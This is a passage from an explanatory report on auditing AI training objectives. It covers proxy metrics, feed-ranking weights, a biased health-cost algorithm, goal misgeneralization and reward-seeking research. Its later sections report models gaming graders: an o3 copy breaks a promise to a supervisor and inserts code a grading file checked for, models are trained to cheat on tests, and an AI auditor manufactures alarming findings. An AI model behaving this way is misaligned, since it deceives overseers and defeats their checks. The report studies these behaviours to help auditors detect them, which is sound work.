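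### The records an auditor needs

An auditor needs a complete list of the reward signals in a run, including those that apply only under certain conditions, such as when the model is given a particular personality. The list should give each signal's weight, the share of prompts it scores and the exact text it receives. The auditor also needs a dated history of changes to any of these, with the reason for each change and the results of testing it alone and together with the other changes.

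The most useful record may be each response's score from every signal, because a total can hide much of this detail. The invented log below comes from a run in which someone raised the weight on approval from 0.3 to 0.4 after step 2,000.

| Training step | Weights (primary, approval) | Average primary score | Average approval score | Average total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.7, 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
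| 2,000 | 0.7, 0.3 | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| 3,000 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| 4,000 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.71 |

The total rises throughout, so a chart of it would suggest that training is going well, but the separate columns show that the primary score began to fall after the change. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, mentions an actual run in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell, and advises checking the reward's components first when reward and test results move in opposite directions.

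To investigate a case like the goblins, an auditor needs the individual responses and not just averages. Each response should come with its prompt, the conditions and the score from each signal, so that the auditor can compare responses to the same task. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, and an auditor with these records could apply this kind of analysis to a suspicious habit. A company that can't store every response could keep a random sample along with the highest-scoring ones. Companies should also record which fine-tuning examples came from earlier models.

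Another useful record is an independent score that never affects training, so the model isn't trained to raise it. Wang and colleagues used their better reward models to score 10% of the training samples purely for monitoring. If the training reward rises and the independent score doesn't, the auditor knows when to start looking for problems.

Companies have to save these records during training, along with copies of the model from different points in the run. Wang and colleagues asked their Qwen models about 300 nonexistent studies, laws, towns and other things. The model invented details 83% of the time before reinforcement learning and 97% afterward. The researchers had kept only the final copy from each run, so they couldn't test when the change happened.

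## How an objective hides in a proxy metric

A company can keep all these records and still train its system toward the wrong thing, because the number it optimizes may be a poor measure of what it wants. Such a number is a *proxy metric*, a measurable quantity used in place of something harder to measure. Schools use test scores as a proxy for learning, and websites use clicks as a proxy for interest.

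*Goodhart's law*, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Part of the reason is statistical. Suppose each item's score is its true value V plus some unrelated noise N, and both follow bell curves centered on zero. The best guess at the true value of an item that scores m is:

m × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(N))

Var is the variance, a measure of how widely a quantity is spread. If the noise varies as much as the value does, an item that scores 4 has an expected true value of 2. Choosing the highest-scoring items still raises the expected true value, but by less than it raises the score. The damage is greater when someone finds a way to raise the score directly. A school that drills its pupils on old exam papers may raise their scores while teaching them less.

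Some proxies are wrong before anyone tries to optimize them. An auditor might find one in the label a model learns to predict, the formula used to rank its outputs, or the business metric the company uses to decide which version to ship.

### Predicting cost instead of medical need

Many US health systems run programs that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use software to find the patients who need them most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines one of the most widely used products. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply software of this kind to about 200 million people a year.

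The researchers had records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. Each year, the software used the previous year's insurance claims to give every patient a risk score. The hospital automatically identified patients with scores above the 97th percentile for the program and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. The researchers compared the scores with how sick the patients turned out to be, measured by diagnoses and laboratory results that the software's developer hadn't trained it to predict.

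The software didn't use race as an input, but at the 97th percentile of the software's scores, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, 26.3% more than the 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anemia than white patients with the same score.

The cause was the label the developer had trained the software to predict, which was each patient's total medical costs. Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, for reasons that probably include poorer access to care and less trust in doctors. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker than a white patient to get the same score.

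A standard accuracy check would not have revealed this, because Black and white patients with similar scores went on to have similar costs. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. Improving the software's cost predictions would not have fixed the problem, because costs understated Black patients' needs.

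Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer selection to measure the effect on who got help. They replaced white patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients just below it until the patients on either side were equally healthy. The share of Black patients among those automatically selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This result measures the size of the disparity but doesn't predict what a retrained model would do. To study retraining, the researchers trained three models of their own on the same kind of data, changing only the label.

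| What the model predicted | Black patients in its top 3% | Share of all costs in its top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in its top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs, from emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

All three models were reasonably good at finding both expensive patients and sick ones, yet the share of Black patients among those selected nearly doubled from the first model to the last. A reviewer who ranked the models by how well they captured costs would have picked the one that selected the fewest Black patients.

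Doctors corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, while choosing those with the worst predicted health would have given 26.9%. Human review is a weak safeguard when reviewers start from a list already sorted by the proxy.

The developer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A new label that combined predicted health and predicted cost reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

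The researchers needed both the target variable and the patients' outcomes to find all this. They could have shown from the scores and outcomes alone that Black patients were sicker at a given score, but they would have had to guess why. If they had seen only the code, they would have known that the target was "total costs" but couldn't have measured the harm. The count of chronic conditions is also a proxy, and the true gap may be larger because people who see doctors less often probably have more undiagnosed illness.

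### Ranking posts by predicted reactions

A social media feed has no single label. The software predicts how likely a user is to react to a post in various ways and combines the predictions:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

Each p is the predicted probability of an action, such as a like or a reply, and each w is the number of points the platform assigns to that action. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) points out that the weights are the platform's judgment of what each reaction is worth.

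In 2018, Facebook announced that it would rank posts to encourage "meaningful social interactions". In 2021, the Wall Street Journal used internal documents to report how Facebook scored those interactions. A like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text 5, and a significant comment 30, with multipliers for how closely the two people were connected. Before any multipliers, ten significant comments in an argument were worth as much as 300 likes. The Washington Post reported later that year that Facebook had cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero in 2020.

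X, formerly Twitter, published its own weights in August 2026. The invented example below uses some of them to compare an informative post with a provocative one. Social Media Today listed these weights, drawing on a Business Insider analysis.

| Predicted action | Points | Informative post | Provocative post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the link to share it | 20 | 0.5% | 0% |
| Replying | 5 | 1% | 8% |
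| Liking | 0.5 | 10% | 4% |
| Choosing "not interested" | −43 | 0% | 0.3% |
| Reporting the post | −234 | 0% | 0.02% |
| **Score** | | **0.20** | **0.24** |

The provocative post wins, although the user is less than half as likely to like it. If the predicted chance of "not interested" were 0.5% instead of 0.3%, the provocative post's score would fall to 0.16 and it would lose. The largest number in the table has little effect here because reports are so rare that the penalty is less than 0.05.

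X's earlier formula, first published in 2023, favored replies more, with a weight of 13.5 on a reply. If that were the only difference, the provocative post would win by 0.92 to 0.29.

Even a full list of weights does not show whether the predictions are slanted. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* (2026) includes the argument that X could favor populist and right-wing accounts without a programmer writing any political rule. If those accounts provoke more reactions through anger and insults, a model trained to predict reactions will rank them higher. An auditor with access to the prediction model could test this by comparing its predictions for similar posts from different accounts.

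### What X's published code leaves out

NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics noted in *What Can We Learn from Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* that X's first release lacked key parameters, features and model weights. The company published a major update in 2025, which added its language model Grok to the system. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) examined that update.

X's released code had about 615,000 lines, too many to read from top to bottom, so Bekavac and Mayer started from the finished feed and traced each decision back to the code and data behind it. They also checked that the live system could reach each piece of code, because X had left old code in the release. Without that check, they would have counted 36 references to parameters that the current system no longer used.

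They found 13 places where the live system depended on something the release didn't contain. They sorted the components into four classes:

| What the release contains | Example | What an auditor still can't determine |
|---|---|---|
| The logic and its parameters | A formula that scales an account's reputation score from 0 to 100 | Nothing about how this component works |
| The logic, with values set elsewhere | A factor that lowers the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, 0.75 by default | Whether X uses 0.75 |
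| A call to an outside system | The step that attaches Grok's annotations to a post | How Grok chooses them |
| Only a name | A list of "evergreen" content | What is on the list |

Most of the components that decide which posts to remove and how to rank the rest fell into the last two classes. The use of Grok made this worse, because the release did not include its prompts or parameters.

The August 2026 release filled some of these gaps. It was 10 to 15 times larger than the previous one, included the weights, and let outsiders run some of the systems, including the ranker, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. Bekavac and Mayer's findings don't describe this version.

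Releasing code cannot prove that X runs it. TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026) reports that X's owner, Elon Musk, promised in July 2026 to open the whole codebase and invite outside reviewers to check that the running system matches it. Those reviewers would need access to X's servers as well as its code.

Published weights can also go out of date quickly. Mick, an X user who follows the releases, reports in the thread *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that the penalty for "not interested" grew from 43.2 points in August to 55.72 in December. But the weight on a like also rose, from 0.5 to 0.708, so the penalty fell relative to likes, from about 86 likes per "not interested" to about 79.

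The same thread describes a response to Goodhart's law. Because replies earn points, some users write posts designed to attract them. X now labels such posts, and according to its description of the label, predicted replies to them earn no points. Mick could not confirm that the rule was active because one switch was missing from the public code.

### Engagement and what users say they want

Weighting likes and replies assumes that a reaction is evidence that the user wants more of the same. Milli, Carroll and colleagues tested this assumption on Twitter in February 2023 (*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, 2025).

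The researchers recruited 806 US users through a crowd-working site. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person, and they also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated both sets in random order, reporting what emotions each tweet expressed, how it made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also rated the author's hostility to the other side and their own view of that side after reading.

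Users choose whom to follow, so comparing the algorithm's choices with recent tweets from followed accounts partly controls for their tastes. The algorithm's selection contained more emotional tweets and more hostility toward political opponents, and it left readers feeling worse about those opponents. Participants did not prefer the political tweets the algorithm chose.

Milli and colleagues had expected the algorithm's tweets to make people happier and less angry, anxious or sad. They reasoned that platforms test their rankings for user retention, and that pleasant feelings would bring people back. Instead, readers reported more of all four emotions.

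The researchers also built each person a third feed from the collected tweets they said they most wanted to see. It had less anger, partisanship and hostility, but it may also have shown people more of what they already believed. Survey answers are therefore also an imperfect target. People may give the answer that sounds best, and survey answers are harder to predict than clicks because far fewer people answer surveys than click on things.

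*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), a more recent study of 715 US users of X, labeled the values that posts express. It describes engagement as at best an indirect proxy for users' stated values and attributes the mismatch to tensions within engagement itself. If that is right, predicting engagement more accurately won't fix the feed, much as predicting cost more accurately wouldn't have fixed the hospital's software.

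### The metric that decides what ships

The metric that decides which version ships is part of a feed's objective, as it is for a chat model, even if the ranking formula leaves it out. If engineers choose the weights by testing which set brings the most users back, an auditor can see in the formula that a reply counts as much as ten likes but may never learn that the weights were chosen for retention.

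Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with its engagement-based feed than with a chronological one. A company that launches whatever increases time spent would have kept the engagement-based feed, even if it knew that users didn't prefer the political tweets the feed selected. Chatbot companies face the same risk. For example, OpenAI's A/B tests favored the flattering GPT-4o update.

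Court filings sometimes show what a company counted as success. In October 2024, NPR reported on internal TikTok documents that faulty redactions had left readable in a lawsuit by the state of Kentucky. TikTok had introduced a tool that prompts teenagers to stop after 60 minutes a day. In TikTok's tests, average use fell only from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107. According to the complaint, TikTok judged the tool by whether it improved public trust through media coverage, so the tool could count as a success even if it barely reduced the time teenagers spent on the app.

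Short tests can also miss a gradual decline. Suppose a company makes 12 launches in a year, and each raises time spent by 1% and lowers the share of users who call their visits worthwhile by 0.3 percentage points. With 20,000 survey responses in each group, a test has a margin of error of about one point, so every launch looks harmless. By year's end, time spent is up almost 13% and the share of users who call their visits worthwhile is down 3.6 points.

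A long-term holdout experiment would reveal that decline. The company keeps a random group of users on the old version for the whole year and compares them with everyone else. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025), a set of proposals from researchers who study recommendation systems, would require platforms to run such experiments continuously for at least 12 months at a time. Platforms would have to publish the combined results and let an independent party audit them. They would also have to measure and publish the total harm to groups at particular risk.

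Under the proposals, platforms would also disclose the input data and weights in their formulas, and the metrics they use to measure long-term value to users. The Knight-Georgetown Institute argues that learning what users value over the long term requires data other than engagement, such as surveys.

Publishing the metrics would add information missing from X's list of weights, but it could still mislead. A company could truthfully publish a survey measure of long-term value while still basing launch decisions on retention. An auditor would need a sample of launch decisions, especially ones where the two measures would have led to different choices, to see which one the company followed.

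Publishing weights also makes them easier to game, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* notes. In *How AI Influences What You See on Facebook and Instagram* (2023), Meta published categories of ranking signals but withheld some that it uses to detect harmful content. Publishing a launch metric carries less of this risk because a single account can barely change a whole platform's retention.

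### Telling a reasonable proxy from a misleading one

Developers can fairly reply that every system needs proxies. Platforms can't survey every user about every post. No single number measures a person's health, but insurers carefully record costs for everyone they cover. The Society of Actuaries evaluated ten widely used health-care algorithms by how well they predicted costs. The hospital's program was also partly meant to save money.

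Whether a proxy is reasonable depends on what it is for. An insurer can sensibly use predicted cost to set a budget, but it is a poor basis for deciding who is sickest. The cases above suggest questions an auditor can ask about any proxy.

| Question | How to check |
|---|---|
| What should the number represent? | Compare the system's stated purpose with the exact variable in the code |
| Do its errors fall mainly on certain people or kinds of content? | Compare groups at the cutoff where decisions happen, using outcomes the developer didn't optimize |
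| Can someone raise it without improving what it represents? | Look for cheap tricks, such as fishing for replies, among the highest-scoring items |
| Would another sensible proxy choose differently? | Retrain or rerank with the alternative and compare what each selects |
| Does an improvement last? | Compare users with a group that has stayed on the old version for a year |

If a company objects that the alternatives would ruin its product, an auditor should ask for the test results behind that claim. According to Milli and colleagues, experts from seven major platforms agreed that using survey answers in ranking can improve retention. DiResta and Kramer (2026) note in *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* that Meta said for years that making its apps meaningfully safer would break them, but agreed to new features and settings for teenagers when it faced nearly every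 state attorney general.

Trying another proxy is often the easiest check, because nobody has to agree on the perfect measure first. If cost and chronic illness had selected nearly the same patients, the choice between them would hardly have mattered. When two sensible proxies select very different people or posts, the company's choice of proxy is also a choice about whom the system serves, and the auditor can ask who made it and why.

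## When a model learns a different goal from the one it was rewarded for

A trained model may pursue something other than what it was rewarded for, even if the company picks a sensible metric, its graders measure that metric correctly and its weights are reasonable. The reward function is a program that runs outside the model, and training does not copy it into the model. Training leaves the model with whatever habits earned high scores. This is a deeper objection to objective audits than missing files or vague documentation, because it applies even to a company with perfect records.

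### The coin at the end of the level

The standard example comes from CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The only reward was 10 points for getting the coin. The agents became good at reaching the end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, agents missed it and still ran to the end.

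Researchers call this failure *goal misgeneralization*. The agent still plays competently but pursues the wrong goal. An auditor who read the reward function would have found nothing wrong, because it gave 10 points for the coin and 0 for everything else, as the designers intended.

In every training level, going to the coin and going to the right end earned the same 10 points, so the training program had no basis for favoring one goal over the other. More levels of the same kind don't help. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that trained on 100,000 levels and still misgeneralized.

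Moving the coin in even a few training levels can do a lot to prevent this. If the coin is always in its usual place, an agent that runs right and an agent that goes to the coin both average 10 points. Suppose the coin is somewhere else in 5% of the levels, and the agent that runs right always misses it there. That agent now averages 9.5 points while the other still averages 10, so training starts to favor going to the coin. Langosco and colleagues found that misgeneralization became less common as they placed the coin randomly more often. When Shah and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization*, an agent trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level could later find it anywhere in the level.

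An auditor with access to CoinRun's levels could have plotted the coin's position and noticed that it never changed. For any system, the auditor can ask what else is true whenever the model earns a high reward. CoinRun has few such coincidences, but millions of chat prompts contain a great many, most of them harmless. Finding a coincidence doesn't show which goal the agent learned. The coin was at the right end and beside a wall, so the agent could have learned to look for the coin, the right end or the wall.

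The same rewards and levels can produce different goals at different points in training. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) describes an agent that learned to find cheese in a maze. In about a third of the episodes the cheese was in the top-left corner, and in the rest it could be anywhere. At first the agent moved up and left at random. Later it headed straight for the top-left region and picked up the cheese if it was on the way. It went directly to the cheese only after more training. If a developer had stopped in the middle phase, the agent would have been seeking the corner, but an auditor would have found nothing wrong in the records. An auditor therefore needs the saved copies of the model as well as the objective.

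### What a reward does to a model

Most reinforcement learning of language models uses policy-gradient methods, which adjust the model's parameters θ roughly as follows:

change in θ ∝ A × ∇ log π(y | x)

Here π(y | x) is the model's probability of writing response y to prompt x, ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction to move the parameters to make y more likely, and A is y's reward minus the average reward for that prompt. If one response earns 1 and another earns 0, the average is 0.5, so A is 0.5 for the better response and −0.5 for the worse one.

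The reward enters this formula only as a multiplier, which carries no information about why a response deserved its score. A model that solves a problem gets the same multiplier as one that copies the user's correct guess.

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), AI safety researcher Alex Turner strongly disagreed with the many people who expected capable agents to become "reward optimizers". Turner uses this term for agents that reliably prefer reward without the task to the task without reward. For example, a reward optimizer that earned its rewards by eating pizza would skip the pizza if it could have the reward anyway. Turner argued that rewards strengthen whatever thinking led to them, and that this thinking needn't be about reward. In 2023 Turner added a note limiting the argument to policy-gradient methods that don't plan with a model of their environment.

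In the discussion thread *when is reward ever the optimization target*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern replied that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. The clearest cases are programs that plan by searching for the actions with the highest predicted reward. These programs use the reward function, or a learned copy of it, to choose actions, so an auditor can learn a great deal about their goals by reading it.

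Another reply, which applies directly to language models, is that a simple training method can produce a model that does something more complicated, including planning to earn reward. If a model sometimes reasons about what its grader will check, and that reasoning raises its scores, a policy-gradient method will strengthen the reasoning along with everything else that helped. Turner's position doesn't rule this out in every case, but it distinguishes this from ordinary reward hacking. A model that writes the expected answers to unit tests into its code has found an unintended solution, which is only weak evidence that it cares about the reward itself.

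By Turner's argument, auditors can't infer a model's goal directly from its reward formula and would do better to look for the habits that happened to accompany high scores.

### How traits spread without a reward of their own

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show how to calculate this. They call a trait a hitchhiker if the reward doesn't target it but training makes it more or less common anyway. For a trait that a reader can judge from the text alone, the change over one training step is:

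ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

T is the average level of the trait, and s is how much of it a particular response has. The weight ω is the response's probability after the step divided by its probability before. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when responses with more of the trait tend to gain probability. The formula is part of the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how natural selection changes the average value of a trait in a population.

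As an invented example, suppose a grader rewards only correct answers, and a model's confident answers are more often correct than its hedged ones.

| Type of answer | Share before | ω | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and confident | 40% | 1.10 | 44% |
| Correct and hedged | 20% | 1.10 | 22% |
| Wrong and confident | 10% | 0.85 | 8.5% |
| Wrong and hedged | 30% | 0.85 | 25.5% |

The share of confident answers rises from 50% to 52.5% in a single step, although the grader ignores tone. The covariance is 0.025, which matches this increase of 2.5 percentage points. Over hundreds of steps, the model could become far more confident, including on questions where confidence isn't justified.

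In a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible responses to each, Soubki and colleagues kept the reward function the same and varied only a trait's initial frequency and its association with good responses. The trait spread when the association was positive and declined when it was negative. An auditor comparing the runs' reward functions would have found no difference.

They also trained a small Qwen model on multiple-choice arithmetic with a suggested answer in each prompt, such as "Another person suggested D." The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. The share of suggestions that were right varied across runs, from 10% to 90%. To measure sycophancy, they swapped one wrong suggestion for another and checked how far the model's answers followed. The equation's estimates closely tracked the measured changes.

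That match is less impressive than it sounds, because ω comes from comparing the model before and after each step, so the equation explains a change that has already happened. To get a rough forecast, an auditor could instead sample responses from the starting model and check which traits go with high scores. In the arithmetic task, the auditor would have needed to know how often the suggestions were right, which is in the training prompts and not in the grader's code.

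The starting model also matters, because training can't amplify a trait that never appears in the model's responses. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* illustrates a rich-get-richer effect, in which tendencies that are already common get more chances to be rewarded. A hitchhiking trait can also spread beyond the conditions in which it was rewarded, as OpenAI's goblins did.

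### Traits that a reader can't see in the data

A reader can see a goblin in a training example, but in *subliminal learning*, a model acquires a trait from data that appears to have nothing to do with it. Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in 2025, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarizes their experiments. They told a "teacher" model something like "You are obsessed with cats" and had it continue sequences of numbers, then trained a "student" model on those numbers. The student sometimes began to name cats as its favorite animal and to open its answers with "Purrfect!", although the data never mentioned cats.

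The effect generally requires the student and teacher to start from the same model or closely related ones. Cloud and colleagues found it reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and also showed it in a small Qwen model. Other researchers found it in a small Gemma model. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. If that is right, the effect may be less of a concern for developers who train all of a model's parameters.

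Even so, when an AI model wrote the data, an auditor can't clear it just by reading it. The auditor should ask which model wrote each part, what instructions it had, and whether it shares an ancestor with the student model. If the answers are worrying, the company can have an unrelated model rewrite a sample of the data. It can then train one copy of the student model on the original sample and another on the rewritten one, and compare the two copies.

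### When the learned goal is the grader's approval

In CoinRun, designers can break the link between the coin and the right end of the level by moving the coin. But the approval of whatever assigns the reward accompanies high reward in every exercise a developer could build. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. They asked one partly trained model for a random odd number. A stray block of metadata in the prompt indicated that a grader would reward even numbers, and the model answered 4.

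Such examples are suggestive, but a capable model may recognize an odd prompt as a test and respond accordingly. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what models believed about their graders through training. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and manuals in which the grader prefers one coding style and another authority, such as users, prefers the opposite. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. The measure is the difference between the copies:

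grader gap = rate of style f when the grader prefers f − rate of style f when the other authority prefers f

The two authorities have to disagree because otherwise a model may infer that one shares the other's preferences. The researchers ran into this problem early on, when they trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership and then gave it documents in which only EU law preferred a certain style. The model reasoned that the leadership must support EU law and adopted the style. A model that learns only what its grader likes could similarly infer that users like the same things.

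The researchers applied the method to four saved copies of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the later copies sided with the grader more than the earlier ones. Gaps between authorities other than the grader changed little, so the later copies hadn't simply become better at learning from documents.

The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), also covers honesty. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain file-editing tool, but then needs that tool to finish the job.

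| Copy of o3 | Broke the promise when documents said the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise when documents said the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late copy had broken its promise at close to the 87% rate before reading any documents. The belief that the grader rewards honesty changed its behavior, even though the same documents said OpenAI's leadership cared only about finishing the task.

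Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models with known goals. It correctly identified models trained to please the grader or the leadership, but on three of four evaluations a model trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader. The average grader gap also rose from 33 to 86 points after Redwood Research trained one of OpenAI's open models to cheat on tests, but only from 2 to 15 points in a similar experiment on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5.

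The o3 results come from one training run, and the trend was much clearer on some evaluations than on others. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the method on Ai2's open model Olmo 3 before and after reinforcement learning and did not find the effect. Reinforcement learning therefore does not always produce reward-seeking. Whether it does may depend on the amount and variety of reinforcement learning and on the starting model.

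### Why variety could make it worse

The theory of how traits spread suggests one reason. In an invented example, a training run makes 100 updates in total, and each update increases by 10% the weight of every strategy that succeeded. A narrow trick works in only one environment. Working out what the grader wants succeeds in all of them, but it starts out 100 times rarer than any of the tricks. With N equally common environments, the ratio of grader-seeking to a given trick ends at:

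0.01 × 1.1^(100 − 100/N)

With one environment, grader-seeking is still 100 times rarer. With two, it is slightly more common than either trick, and with ten it is about 53 times as common as each. The amount of training is the same in all three cases. The example assumes that grader-seeking scores as well as the tricks do and carries over perfectly from one environment to another. Neither will be exactly true in real training.

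*Physics of RL* uses a fuller toy model to reach a similar hypothesis, that enough additional variety can make reward-seeking reasoning dominate even if it starts out rarer. Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework Apollo Research published in December 2026 with coauthors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, also predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favors strategies that work across environments. The researchers have checked the framework's account of how traits change against several training setups. Whether variety produces reward-seeking in the largest commercial runs is a separate question that a company's own records could help answer.

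Developers can fix a CoinRun-style mistake with varied training, but that training may also encourage a model to pursue the grader's approval. Such a model would be hard to correct with more training, because it does well whenever it guesses the grader's preferences correctly.

It also makes the grader's contents more important to inspect. A reward-seeking model may look for flaws in a grader, whereas a model that has learned only a collection of habits would have to hit on them by chance during training. One partly trained copy of o3 inserted irrelevant code into its answer because a grading file in its workspace checked for that code. An auditor should therefore check what each grader rewards and what the model can find out about it from sources such as visible test files, scoring instructions and training documents that describe how AI companies grade their models. Models can be wrong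 about their graders, so the auditor needs to check the model's beliefs about the grader as well as the grader's actual code.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motivations similar to seeking approval on the current task are at least as plausible and carry different risks. An auditor who tests only for reward-seeking could miss these motivations.

### Using the objective as evidence

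Reading the objective is still the quickest way to work out which goals a model might have learned. The auditor can list goals that would have earned about the same reward, then design a test where they would lead to different behavior.

| What the training records show | Goals that would score about equally well | A test that separates them |
|---|---|---|
| The coin is always at the far right | Reach the coin, or run right | Move the coin |
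| Users' suggestions are nearly always correct | Solve the problem, or copy the suggestion | Suggest wrong answers |
| The model can read the tests that score its code | Write working code, or satisfy those tests | Run the code on cases the tests don't cover |
| A grader checks honesty in every exercise | Be honest, or look honest to a grader | Change what the model believes the grader rewards |

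Without the records, a tester would have to guess which situations to try. AuditBench found that automated auditors often miss hidden behaviors when they work from the outside. Automated auditors can also learn the wrong goal. *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* (Rosu and Wang, 2026) describes an AI auditor that was rewarded for how concerning its findings were and learned to manufacture alarming ones. Comparing two investigations and rewarding the better one worked better, though the researchers also had to include models with nothing to find.

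Behavior can also leave a model's goal unclear, since a reward-seeking model has an incentive to do well on a test it recognizes. Evidence from inside the network can help. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where the model wrote nothing about grading. When Anthropic's researchers weakened Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader, the model's behavior changed and its training reward fell. This is stronger evidence than the monitor's because it shows that the representation affected the model's behavior. Neither result establishes that the models pursued approval for its own sake.

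An auditor may find that training rewarded honesty and that the model answers honestly in tests. If there is no sign that the model's honesty depends on a grader, the auditor has good reason to think that the training worked. But if the model stops being honest when it believes nobody is grading it, the objective was sound and the model learned a different goal.

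## Model cards, Reward Reports and other written accounts of objectives

Most customers, journalists and outside researchers will never see a company's training records, so they depend on what the company writes about its models. Several standard documents exist for this purpose, but the most widely used ones give little space to describing the reward.

### Model cards and datasheets

A *model card* is a one- or two-page document that accompanies a trained model. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu et al., 2018) proposed the format because people kept discovering the faults of commercial AI systems only after release. Joy Buolamwini, for example, was a graduate student when she noticed that face recognition products already on sale couldn't pick out her face. The card's main purpose is therefore to show how well a model works for different people and in different conditions.

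The model card template has nine sections. The closest it comes to the objective is one line for "training algorithms, parameters, fairness constraints or other applied approaches, and features". The metrics section covers the numbers developers use to evaluate the finished model, not the ones they use to train it. Developers also don't have to reveal proprietary training techniques.

For many models of that time, one line was enough to describe the objective. A sample card for a smile detector for photos gives the loss function (cross-entropy, a standard choice) and the public dataset, and states that annotators judged smiles by appearance, not emotion. An expert could work out most of the objective from that. Another sample card covers a toxic-comment detector trained on labels from crowdworkers, who counted a comment as toxic if it was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and "likely to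 make you leave a discussion". This definition shows that the program predicts how people will react to a comment, not whether the comment breaks a rule. But a chat model has a reward model, many other graders and a set of weights, which are too much to describe in one line.

Datasheets do a similar job for data. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) took the idea from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet describing its characteristics. An auditor of preference data would find several of its questions helpful, such as what the dataset was for, what label or target each item has, what errors the dataset contains, who collected it and for what pay, and whether the creators kept the raw version. The last answer could show whether the individual annotators' labels still exist.

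However, a datasheet describes a dataset, and a company makes many of the important decisions afterward. A perfect datasheet for a set of preference pairs could leave out whether the company trained a reward model on them and how much weight it gave that model's scores.

*From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025) counts more than 2,000 citations for each of the two formats and notes that developers use model cards on Hugging Face, a site for sharing open models.

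### Reward Reports

The white paper *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) divides any machine learning task into data, a model and an optimization problem, meaning the reward. Datasheets describe the data and model cards describe the model, so the white paper proposes a third document for the reward. In *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022) turned the proposal into a six-section template. With help from Meta's team, they also filled it in for BlenderBot 3, a chatbot Meta released in August 2022.

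| Section | What the writer should record | What the BlenderBot 3 report contains |
|---|---|---|
| System details | Who runs the system and when the reward is in use | Meta AI; training began on June 15, 2022 |
| Optimization intent | The goal, the metrics in the reward, other metrics to watch, known failures | Several possible goals with no settled priority; users' votes and safety classifiers |
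| Institutional interface | Who is affected and how they can contest decisions | Users and the public; no direct recourse beyond downvotes and written feedback |
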